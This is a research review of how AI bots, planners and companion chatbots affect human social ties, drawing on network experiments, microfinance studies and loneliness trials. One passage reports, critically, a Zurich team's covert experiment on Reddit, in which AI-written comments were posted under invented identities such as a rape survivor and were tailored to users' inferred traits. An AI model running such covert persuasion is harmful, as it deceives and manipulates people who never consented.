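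They also tried the method on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. For a new recommendation algorithm, comparing users gave changes of 0.08%, −0.12% and 0.29% on three confidential measures of interaction. Comparing pairs gave 1.01%, 0.62% and 1.12%. The difference is in the expected direction, but under the most cautious error estimate none of these results was statistically significant. Comparing pairs also leaves less data to work with. If 10% of users have an assistant, only about 1% of ties join two users who both have one.

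The bigger problem is that Li and colleagues assume that what happens between two people depends only on whether those two have the feature. *Design-based edge-level causal inference with machine learning assisted covariate adjustment* (2026) makes the same assumption. It's reasonable when the outcome is the length of a phone call, but Li and colleagues warn that it suits effects that build up and spread over a long period less well, and friendships are a good example. Kuriksha and Hung (2026), in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes*, describe a newer method from Meta that gives each tie the treatment of the two users it joins, chosen at random if theirs differ. But it still measures outcomes for users, so it doesn't answer the question about ties.

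### When a small trial gets the direction wrong

In the friendship example, the small trial at least found a loss. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where even the direction of the effect depended on how many people took part. Health workers visited households in Honduran villages every month for 22 months. The researchers randomised which households received the visits and what share of households in each village received them, from none to all. They then asked 8,331 people in 110 villages whom they went to for health advice and who came to them.

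Compared with people in villages that had no visits, people ended up with 6.4% fewer advice ties in villages where 5% to 30% of households got the visits, and 7.2% more where at least half did. Averaged over all the villages, the effect was only 0.06%. The researchers suggest that people who had received the training stopped relying on untrained neighbours and looked for other trained people, who were scarce in the first group of villages and common in the second.

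An AI assistant could easily have the same property as a health visitor. A trial in which one employee in ten has the assistant may be of very little use for predicting what happens in an office where everybody has it.

Some of the other Honduran figures need more careful interpretation. In villages with few visits, untreated people who began with a tie to a treated person lost 54% of their advice ties relative to untreated people in villages with no visits. Everyone in the first group had at least one advice tie at the start, while the comparison group included people with none. People with more ties have more to lose, so part of the 54% probably reflects how the researchers picked the group. The researchers give a similar selection explanation for the growth in ties among people who had no treated contacts.

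### Randomising whole communities

If people mainly affect others in their own community, researchers can randomise whole communities, giving the AI to everyone in some villages, schools or offices and to nobody in the others. They then calculate a statistic such as modularity or assortativity on each community's human-only graph and compare the averages. Effects can spread within a community without invalidating the comparison. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) calls this assumption partial interference, meaning that people affect others inside their own cluster but not outside it.

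Giving the AI to some communities and comparing them with others assumes that its effects don't spread from one community to another. This is plausible for remote villages with few ties between them, but much less so for X or Instagram, where any division into communities will leave many ties across the boundaries. If the AI's effects spread to the comparison communities and push them the same way, the experiment will underestimate the effect. Analysing only the people in a community who used the AI would also bias the estimate, because people who choose to use it differ from those who don't.

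A company that plans to give everybody an AI product eventually can still randomise the order in which communities get it. Communities that are still waiting serve as the comparison for those that already have it. This staggered release adds little work if the company already planned to release the product in stages, but the comparison group shrinks with every stage and then disappears. After that, researchers can only compare communities that have had the product for longer with those that have had it for less time.

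### Loans that cost non-borrowers their friends

A study of microfinance, or small loans to poor households, illustrates why whole communities matter. In *Changes in Social Network Structure*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024) studied 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. In 2006, a lender planned to enter all of them. By the end of 2010 it had reached 43, and then a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. The researchers surveyed the villages' networks before any loans arrived and again in 2012. They counted two households as tied if their members interacted in any of 12 ways, such as visiting, borrowing rice, giving advice or going to temple together.

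Microfinance wasn't randomly assigned to villages, so the researchers used difference-in-differences. Density, the share of all possible ties that exist, fell by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points more in villages with microfinance than in villages without it, or about 11% of the starting level.

Only 18.5% of households in those villages took a loan. If the whole loss had been in borrowers' ties, they would have had to lose 47% of them, which the researchers considered implausible. So they looked at households that were unlikely to borrow.

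Comparable households were hard to find because nobody in the villages without microfinance had the chance to borrow. The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict borrowing in the villages with microfinance, and used it to sort households in all 75 villages into likely and unlikely borrowers. The table gives the share of ties from 2006 that still existed in 2012, calculated from the researchers' estimates without control variables.

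| Households joined by the tie | Villages without microfinance | Villages with microfinance | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely to borrow | 48.2% | 42.4% | −5.8 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 45.7% | 40.8% | −4.9 |
| Both likely to borrow | 49.0% | 47.1% | −1.9 |

Ties between two unlikely borrowers declined at least as much as any others, and the drop in ties between two likely borrowers was too small to distinguish from chance. The rate of new ties between unlikely borrowers also fell, by 2.3 percentage points from a base of 7.5%. Ties through which people gave or received advice broke at a similar rate to financial ones.

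A study of only the villages with microfinance would have found that ties between likely borrowers survived better than ties between unlikely ones, 47.1% against 42.4%, and might well have wrongly concluded that the loans preserved friendships. The loss of ties appears only when these villages are compared with villages without microfinance.

The sorting of households was imperfect. Some "unlikely" households borrowed, though much less than the others. The share of households that the random forest classified as likely borrowers was also about 21 percentage points lower in villages with microfinance than in villages without it, so the two sets of villages weren't perfectly matched. A simpler classification method showed no such imbalance and gave similar results in Karnataka.

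A randomised trial in the city of Hyderabad, which the researchers used to check these findings, is more reassuring. A different lender had randomly chosen 52 of 104 neighbourhoods to enter first and entered the others two years later. In 2010, the same crisis ended lending in all of them, after about four years of loans in the early neighbourhoods and a year and a half in the late ones. When the researchers asked about networks in 2012, two years after the loans stopped, density was still about 21% lower in the early neighbourhoods, and ties between unlikely borrowers were again scarcer.

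This trial's weaknesses are different from those of the Karnataka study. No one surveyed the networks before the loans, and the researchers estimated who was tied to whom from questions such as how many households with five or more children people knew. Even so, the two studies agree on the surprising result.

Banerjee and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people keep up friendships by going to places like the town square or the tea shop. People who can get a loan have less reason to go. Everyone else then meets fewer people there, so they go less often too, and friendships between people who never wanted a loan fade. The researchers say other mechanisms could be at work. In Hyderabad, when an unlikely borrower's income fell by one rupee, spending on things other than food fell by about 0.06 rupees in the late neighbourhoods and about 0.13 in the early ones. This suggests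 that the lost friendships left households in the early neighbourhoods with fewer people to help them through a bad month.

The same thing could happen with an AI assistant. If half the office stops going to the kitchen to ask each other questions, two colleagues who never use the assistant may also stop running into each other. Comparing users with non-users would not detect this, and neither would the pair method, which assumes that a tie depends only on the two people it joins.

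### How many communities are enough?

Randomising communities has a price, which is that each community counts as roughly one observation, however many people live in it. With G communities in each arm of the experiment (with the AI and without it), the smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect is about

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × s × √(2/G)

Here s is the standard deviation of the statistic across communities, or how much they would differ anyway. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real.

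Suppose the statistic is assortativity and s is 0.10. With 50 communities in each arm, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.10 × 0.2, or 0.056. With 200 in each arm, it is 0.028, so halving the detectable effect takes four times as many communities. With nine in each arm, the number of groups PacSocial had, it would be 0.13, so only a very large change would be detectable.

Adding people to each community helps only as far as it makes that community's statistic less noisy. Measuring each community beforehand is often a better use of money, because s is then the standard deviation of the *change*. If communities' earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable effect with 50 communities in each arm falls from 0.056 to about 0.035. If the correlation is below 0.5, simply subtracting the earlier score makes the smallest detectable effect larger.

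By the same arithmetic, the microfinance study was too small to reliably detect the effect it estimated. The standard error of its density estimate in Karnataka was 0.7 percentage points, so an effect had to be about 2.0 points (2.8 times the standard error) for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The estimated effect was only 1.2 to 1.3 points. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 1.3 points, the study would have needed about 170 villages instead of 75. As one would expect from a study of this size, the p-values for density were about 0.07 to 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The results for ties between unlikely borrowers were much clearer (p = 0.002) and are the better reason to believe the study.

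With only one community that has the AI and one that doesn't, G is 1 and researchers can't estimate s. *Testing for Differences in Stochastic Network Structure* (2019) offers a way to test whether the two networks still differ by more than chance. But communities can differ for many reasons, so the test can't show that the AI caused the difference.

### Selection or influence?

Researchers often have no experiment, only records of who was tied to whom and who used the AI. Suppose these records show that people who use an AI companion are mostly friends with other users. This could be selection, where users prefer each other's company, in which case the AI has changed the network. It could also be influence, where people start using a companion because their friends do, without the AI having changed the network.

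A third possibility is that something else produced both the friendships and the AI use. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight because of their injuries. Anyone who didn't know about the injuries might think one friend's weight had affected the other's. With AI companions, the hidden factor might be loneliness or working night shifts.

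*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally can't separate selection, influence and the effects of people's own traits without strong assumptions, because all three can produce the same patterns. These assumptions may be about how the process works, which traits the researcher has measured, or both.

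Knowing the order of events helps only to a degree, because repeated surveys can miss changes that happen between them. *Dynamic Networks and Behavior*, by Steglich, Snijders and Pearson, describes two pupils who don't drink and aren't friends in one survey, and who still don't drink but are friends in the next. They may have chosen each other as non-drinkers, as the surveys suggest, or one may have started drinking between surveys and stopped after the other befriended them to help. From data on a Scottish school, the paper calculates that another 7–10% of changes, on top of those observed, had cancelled out between surveys.

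Their solution is the stochastic actor-oriented model, which fills in the time between surveys with many small simulated steps. At each step, the model picks one person at random, who can add one tie, drop one tie or do nothing. Every option gets a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as whether the tie would be mutual, whether it would close a triangle and whether the two people are alike. The probability of each option is

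probability = exp(score of this option) / sum of exp(score) over all options

Suppose Ana can befriend someone who uses an AI companion, befriend someone who doesn't, or do nothing. If the first option scores 0.7 and the other two score 0, she has about a 50% chance of choosing the first and about a 25% chance of choosing each of the others.

A second set of steps lets people change their behaviour, such as starting or stopping use of the companion, with scores that can depend on what their friends do. The computer repeats the simulation, adjusting the weights until the simulated networks resemble the observed ones. The weight on similarity when people choose ties measures selection, and the weight on friends' behaviour when people choose their own behaviour measures influence. Because the model estimates both together, each estimate takes account of the other. *Co-evolution of the global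 research collaboration network and the performance of nations* (2026), for example, uses the model to examine whether countries choose research partners by performance or perform better because of their partners.

The main alternative, the temporal exponential random graph model, has no small steps. It gives a probability to the whole network at one survey, given the networks at earlier ones:

P(network now, given earlier networks) = exp(weighted sum of features) / sum of the same expression over all possible networks

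The features can include memory, such as how many pairs kept the status they had last time. Even the eight-person office has 28 pairs and so about 268 million possible networks, which makes the sum in the denominator so large that researchers approximate it. This model makes fewer assumptions about how people decide, but in its basic form it explains only ties. It can estimate whether users of an AI companion go on to befriend each other. Estimating whether people's ties influence who uses the companion requires a separate model.

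The choice between the two models can affect the answer. Leifeld and Cranmer (2015), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model*, note that earlier studies often got considerably different estimates from the two models, even with nearly identical specifications. In simulations, Leifeld and Cranmer found that each model predicted ties better when the data fitted its assumptions. They recommend checking which model better predicts data the researcher has held back.

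Researchers disagree about whether the actor-oriented model can separate selection from influence. Steglich and colleagues present it as a way to do so, while *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) calls this a "widespread misconception". The model probably can separate them if its assumptions about the process are correct and the researcher has measured every trait that drives both friendships and behaviour. If loneliness drives both and nobody measured it, the model will attribute its effect to selection, influence or both.

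The model also suits AI participants poorly. It assumes that members control their outgoing ties and change them one at a time, based on the network's current state. The article containing Hwang and colleagues' account also describes another Twitter contest in 2011, in which the winning bot followed all 500 of its targets. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the model to the human-only graph and treating AI use as a behaviour of each person. But if they do this in a single community, the model can only compare people who use the AI with people who don't. If both groups lost ties equally, the loss would look like a general tendency to have fewer friends, and the results would not connect it to the AI.

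## What happens when bots can alter ties in controlled experiments?

PacSocial's test on Twitter had no comparison groups, so nobody could be sure which follows the bots had caused. A paid game avoids this problem because researchers can record every tie, decide which groups get bots, and repeat the game with new people. The drawback is that the ties last about half an hour.

### Bots that offer a way out

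In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) put 1,024 people into 64 groups of 16. In the main experiment, each person started with a dollar and random ties to about four others, whom they knew only by made-up names. In each of 30 rounds, people made a single choice that applied to all their neighbours. They could cooperate, which cost them 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, or defect, which cost and gave nothing. After each round, the game picked 5% of all pairs and let one person in each pair break their tie, or form one if there was none, without the other's consent.

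Suppose you cooperate with five neighbours, three of whom also cooperate. You pay 25 cents and receive 30. If you drop one of the two defectors, you pay 20 cents and still receive 30, so your gain rises from 5 cents to 10. If you keep both and a third defector attaches to you, you pay 30 cents and gain nothing. A defector with the same three cooperating neighbours earns 30 cents no matter how many other defectors it is tied to.

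In some groups, each person also had a tie to a bot, which always cooperated and offered that person an extra chance to change a tie with someone else. Shirado and Christakis tested three rules for these offers, each in eight groups.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
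| To form a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To cut a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated but made no offers had little effect, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's previous move.

The often-quoted rise from 60.4% to 79.4% therefore comes from only eight of the 64 groups. Those eight also happened to start low, since the average across conditions was 68.2%. Comparing the last rounds is safer, and there the gap between these groups and those without bots was 43 percentage points. The effect is probably real, because by the formula for the smallest detectable effect, eight groups per condition are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 18 points, if groups differed as much at the end as at the start.

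The bots that offered ties to cooperators failed because defectors could accept the offers too, which left cooperators with more people to pay for. When bots offered to cut ties with defectors, people lost ties at first but then formed new ones, and by the last round they had about as many as people in groups without bots. A researcher who counted ties only at the beginning and end could easily have missed the change.

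Who was tied to whom did change. Cooperators clustered together (homophily by behaviour) only under this rule, and they gradually came to earn more than defectors. The clustering came partly from selection, because people cut ties with defectors, and probably partly from influence, because people with mostly cooperative neighbours were more likely to cooperate.

None of this would show up in the bots' centrality, because each bot had a single tie, so no path between two people ran through it and its betweenness was zero. But the bots did alter the full graph. Shirado and Christakis describe the 16 bot ties as 11.8% of all possible connections, but most possible ties between people didn't exist at the start, so bot ties made up nearly a third of the actual ones. Counting the bots as members lowers the average number of ties per member from 4.4 to 3.2, which is purely a composition effect.

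### One bot that drifted to the edge

For a second experiment, with 128 of the 1,024 people, Shirado and Christakis gave each group a single bot with five ties and a more flexible rule:

1. If a person tied to the bot has just defected, the bot drops them and connects to a cooperator.
2. If the person cooperated but has a neighbour who defected, the bot offers to cut that tie.
3. If the person and all their neighbours cooperated, the bot offers a tie to another cooperator.

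Cooperation was again significantly higher than without bots, and cooperators clustered. In the later rounds, more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions to cooperators. The same kind of introduction had failed when bots made it from the first round, but by the later rounds the people the bot introduced had few defectors around them.

The bot greatly changed the ties between people but moved to the edge of the network, which is the opposite of centrality capture. An audit that looked for AI accounts in central positions would have missed its effect. Shirado and Christakis think people kept cooperation going by themselves after the early interventions. That is plausible, but the bot stayed until the end, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if it had left.

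### A planner that kept defectors connected

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) kept the payoffs but replaced the bots with one "social planner". The planner took the whole network and everyone's latest choice as input and recommended ties to make or break, but people could refuse. It had no ties of its own, so it was a recommender rather than an AI participant. The full graph was therefore identical to the human-only graph, and there was no composition effect to remove.

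The Google DeepMind team first built simulated players that imitated how people had behaved in earlier games. A neural network then learned to be the planner by trial and error, over up to 50 million simulated rounds. The researchers tested it on 208 people, who played 15 rounds in 13 groups. Cooperation ended at 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose ties could not change and 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations.

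McKee and colleagues worked out the planner's rule from its recommendations.

| Pair | Chance of recommending a new tie | Chance of recommending a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, the planner often connected defectors to cooperators, and later it increasingly separated them. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that followed the same pattern. It recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With 224 new people, the rule worked about as well as the neural network.

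The planner's groups also had unusually many ties, which alone could have explained its success. To check, the researchers tested a planner that produced a similar number of ties but ignored how people behaved, and cooperation fell.

The resulting networks look quite different from those of 2020. Cooperators made up 96.7% of a densely connected core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. At the end, the average cooperator had 6.2 more ties than the average defector. But defectors stayed connected to cooperators, who made up nearly all of their few neighbours. Assortativity by behaviour was close to zero, at −0.06. Density probably explains part of this. Several groups ended up fully connected, and a fully connected group of 16 always has an assortativity of −1/15, or about −0.07.

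Two interventions produced nearly the same rate of cooperation, 79.4% and 77.7%, through different network structures. Only one sorted people by behaviour. Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators throughout the planner's games, so people can't have started cooperating only because cooperating earned more.

McKee and colleagues also tested a clustering rule modelled on the 2020 bots, and cooperation ended at 61.2%, well short of the original 79.4%. The new games were half as long, and a central planner, rather than cooperative bots inside the network, made the offers. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered, so the 79.4% is best treated as the result of one particular set-up.

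Later planners have mostly allocated money instead of changing ties. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to allocate resources among people who could keep them or return them with interest. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) puts a similar planner into a simulated network.

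### When the network is fixed

A bot's position mattered much more in an earlier experiment with fixed ties. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an experiment with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each person had to choose one of three colours so that no two neighbours matched, and could see only their neighbours' colours. In most networks, bots took three of the positions. The researchers varied where the bots were placed and how often they picked a colour at random.

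Only one of the nine combinations was significantly better than people alone. When bots that chose randomly 10% of the time held the three best-connected positions, the median time to a solution fell from 232 seconds to 103. With nine comparisons, one might appear significant by chance, and this result (p = 0.015) would not pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. However, times were similar in a further experiment in which people knew about the bots.

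Central bots that never chose randomly reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. This fits a conjecture by Hemmatian and colleagues that an AI hub speeds up agreement but can lock a group into a poor solution when the problem is hard. The experiment can't show whether an AI would become a hub, because the researchers placed the bots at the center.

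Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, asked how many bots a fixed network should contain. Their answer comes from mathematics and simulation, without human subjects. Simulated people, each with k neighbours, tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Helping a neighbour costs c and gives the neighbour b. Without bots, cooperation loses out if b/c is less than k. Bots that reward cooperators and give defectors nothing tip the balance once their share of the network exceeds

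minimum share = (k × c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

In the main example, k is 4 and b/c is 3.5, which gives a minimum of about 5%. Cooperation is highest when bots make up 40% to 50% of the network. Above that share, the bots separate cooperators from each other and stop cooperation from spreading.

Even bots that do nothing help cooperation once they exceed about 17% of the network, because they take up places that defectors might have filled. But they take up cooperators' places too. At 40% bots, the best share for cooperation in the model, a person with four neighbours has on average only 2.4 human ones. That share is not a sound target for a real platform. It could be bad for human contact, which the model doesn't count as a benefit, and the model's formulas assume that earnings have only a tiny effect on whom people copy. Hemmatian and colleagues also expect an intermediate optimum, but with only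 a few well-placed AI agents, and they warn that teams in which people are the minority lose trust.

### Language models on a grid

Newer experiments replace simple bots with language models, but most keep the network fixed. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, participants read short stories from neighbouring positions, picked one and elaborated on it. Some grids had only people, some only GPT-4o, and some an equal mix. Stories in the mixed grids were about as diverse as those in the human-only grids at first, but were the most diverse of the three groups by the end.

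Each of the 879 people contributed once and left. A "tie" in this experiment joins two positions on the grid, and the people who fill them never meet. The experiment shows how text changes as it passes between people and AI, but it contains no relationships that could form or break.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of grid for statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants chose and rewrote the statement they thought the group would accept. After eight rounds, the correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.61 in a grid that was half people and half Grok, and 0.13 in a grid of only people. Selection could not have contributed to either correlation because nobody could choose a neighbour. On a platform, an analyst might read 0.61 as strong homophily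 and suspect that the AI had sorted people.

The gap between the two grids with people may be due to chance, because Gaubert and colleagues ran each only once. They ran the AI-only grid 21 times, and the confidence interval for its average implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.4. If grids with people vary as much, two runs of the same grid could easily differ by 0.48. The researchers call their results preliminary and plan to repeat the experiments.

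### Two experiments on Reddit

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Reddit, where people can form whatever ties they like. The researchers gave small awards to fairly inexperienced users. Each award came with a scripted message from an account that either looked human or called itself a bot. The message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that they had won a lottery. The researchers followed 2,442 posts and comments, including those from a group that got no award.

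The awards did not make people more active. Lottery awards from bots seemed to make them less active, but with this many comparisons that could be chance. The clearest result was that people were more likely to send a private message to the "human" account than to the bot. That message is a new tie, although it went to an undercover researcher. Oda and colleagues also counted the replies that users received, but they didn't report whether ties among other users changed. They saved whole threads with usernames, so somebody could still check.

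The paper acknowledges that the recipients had not consented. The London School of Economics had approved the design, and the researchers screened out sensitive topics before making any award.

A team from the University of Zurich took far greater liberties. Change My View is a Reddit community where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025, its moderators disclosed that the team had spent months posting more than a thousand AI-written comments there under false identities. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a language model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their posting history. The team's draft reported that its comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

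The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had manipulated people who came to discuss personal views. Reddit condemned the experiment and threatened legal action. Science reported the dispute in *'Unethical' AI research on Reddit under fire* (O'Grady, 2025). The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, and that asking for consent would have spoiled a test of an important risk. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

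The researchers were right that covert persuasion is hard to study openly, but that doesn't justify inventing a rape survivor, and they could have tested the same arguments without one. We can also learn very little about networks from the results, because deltas measure changes of opinion and the draft did not examine ties between users. Every AI comment added a reply to the record, so anyone who maps the community's conversations from those months will count the fake accounts as people unless those accounts are removed.

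Consent would be even harder to get for an experiment on ties, because a bot that persuades Ana to drop Ben also affects Ben, who may never have heard of the study. Secrecy may not always be necessary, though. The 2020 bots that offered to cut ties with defectors also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The messages sent to Oda and colleagues' accounts suggest that a label matters more when the bot itself seeks contact.

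### From a half-hour game to a friendship

| Experiment | Could people change their ties? | Ties measured | Time in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and Christakis (2017) | No | None as an outcome | 5 minutes at most |
| Shirado and Christakis (2020) | Yes | All, in every round | About 24 minutes |
| McKee and colleagues | Yes, except in static groups | All, in every round | About 27 minutes |
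| Shiiku and colleagues | No | None | One story each |
| Gaubert and colleagues | No | Only agreement between fixed neighbours | One statement each |
| Oda and colleagues | Yes | Messages to the awarding account, replies received | One award, then nine days of records |
| Zurich team | Yes | None reported | Comment threads |

In the two experiments that measured every tie, the ties vanished when the session ended. There are still some reasons to take such games seriously. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* argues that they capture two real tendencies, to slack off in larger groups and to copy the people around us. Shirado and Christakis cite evidence that people's choices in similar games correlate with how they behave in a real situation. But this evidence is about cooperation, not about whether people keep their friends.

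In the game, dropping a defector saves a player 5 cents a round and costs nothing. Players know only how a neighbour behaved, so one selfish round is enough for a bot to suggest ending the tie. Outside the game, friends have a history and help each other in more than one way. A colleague who never does the washing-up may also cover your shifts. So people would presumably ignore many of the same suggestions if they came from an assistant on their phone.

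The bots also created more chances to change ties, which were scarce in the game. They raised the share of pairs with such a chance from 5% to 16% per round. With random offers alone, cooperation ended at 68.1%, compared with 36.4% without bots. That is about 32 of the 43 points between the best condition and no bots. Aiming the offers at defectors added the other 11. On Instagram, people can unfollow anyone at any moment, so a bot there might add only something like the 11-point gain from targeting.

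Real networks could also react more strongly than those in the games. In the microfinance villages, even people who never wanted a loan lost friends. A game that lasts half an hour and has no everyday meeting place, such as a tea shop, can't produce losses like these. Trials of companion chatbots have run longer, following people for weeks. To learn whether the ties a bot introduces last, researchers could randomly assign whole halls of new university students to receive introductions or not, with everyone's consent, and ask a year later who is still friends with whom.

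## Do people turn to each other less when they can turn to an AI?

Most trials of companion chatbots measure how lonely people feel but not whom they see. Loneliness doesn't reliably track social ties, because people can feel lonely despite a full calendar or feel fine for weeks after falling out with an old friend. A few trials have also counted meals, meetings or conversations with other people, which provides limited evidence about ties.

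### Four weeks of personal conversations

The largest of these trials took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the people asked to talk to an AI were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. A Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to an AI spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

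The researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), made two opposite predictions. Talking to an AI might help people cope with their feelings and make them readier to see others, so they would eat fewer meals alone. Or the AI might be a comfortable replacement for other people, so they would eat more meals alone. The dinners fit the second prediction. The plan also suggests that an AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel could make the quarrel harder to mend. The researchers can't check this directly because they never saw the conversations.

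Senik had used a question about shared meals before. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire*, a report on a French quarterly survey, found that the number of lunches and dinners people had shared in the past week was strongly correlated with their life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. People can also say how many meals they shared more easily than how many friends they have. However, counting shared meals measures contact better than it measures ties. A woman who has dinner with her husband every evening scores seven with a single tie, while a woman who lives alone and has dinner with a different friend each Saturday scores one.

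We can be more confident about the direction of the French effects than about their importance, because a trial this large can detect changes too small for participants to notice. With the planned 4,000 or so people finishing in each group, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of solitary dinners a week has a standard deviation of 2.5, an effect of that size is 0.15 dinners a week, or one extra dinner alone about every seven weeks.

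The bigger weakness is that the control group had no daily task. Someone who spends ten minutes a day going over their worries might feel worse even if they used a paper diary. If so, part of the effect would appear without any AI.

### Trials that gave everyone something to do

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) avoided this problem by giving the control group word games such as Wordle, while the other group chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot. Both groups did their task for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 of the 183 people who started finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

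On days 7 and 14, people in the chatbot group said they wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on day 7, on a scale from 1 to 5). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot may have made people want more human company, or it may have reminded them of what they lacked. In either case, they don't seem to have been losing interest in others.

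Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported more positive effects on their relationships with family and friends. But they scored no better or worse on a standard questionnaire about social health. A person's belief that a chatbot has improved their friendships is weak evidence about those friendships, especially when researchers haven't asked the friends.

In a trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about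 2% in each of the other two.

The students who had texted a person were also the most likely to keep going after the study ended. This may be the most interesting result for a network researcher, because some of the pairs seem to have been turning into actual ties. The trial doesn't show that Sam displaced anyone's friends, and the researchers warn against reading it as evidence of harm. But it does suggest that spending the same few minutes a day texting a person instead of Sam could have produced a more lasting connection.

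A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025 had 981 participants, but all of them used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation. That fits the French result, since the French participants were told to talk about personal matters. The better-known finding, which 404 Media also reports, is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. But people chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

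### Why the results differ

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the French trial. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes experiments in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In another experiment, people had such a conversation every day for a week. The findings can be reconciled because these experiments show that a conversation can help at the time, whereas the French trial measured how people were doing after a month.

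In the UBC trial, students were in a better mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of chats made them no less lonely than two weeks of journal entries did.

Small samples explain some of the remaining disagreement between the trials. Guingrich and Graziano's trial, with about 77 people in each group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The UBC trial, with about 100 in each group, could reliably detect differences of about 0.40 or more. If daily conversations with a chatbot changed loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, trials of this size would miss the effect about nine times out of ten. So the Replika trial's finding of no significant effect doesn't contradict the French trial's finding of more loneliness.

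The participants also differed. New students meet dozens of strangers in their first weeks, and the UBC researchers say a chatbot might do more for isolated older people. An average over thousands of French adults could hide an effect on such a group, although the analysis plan includes a comparison of people who started out lonely with people who didn't.

### A year of companionship

Nobody has randomly assigned people to a chatbot for a year, so evidence on longer use comes from surveys that follow people over time. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they reported feeling more emotionally isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato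 Chips*. People who felt more isolated also went on to use chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size.

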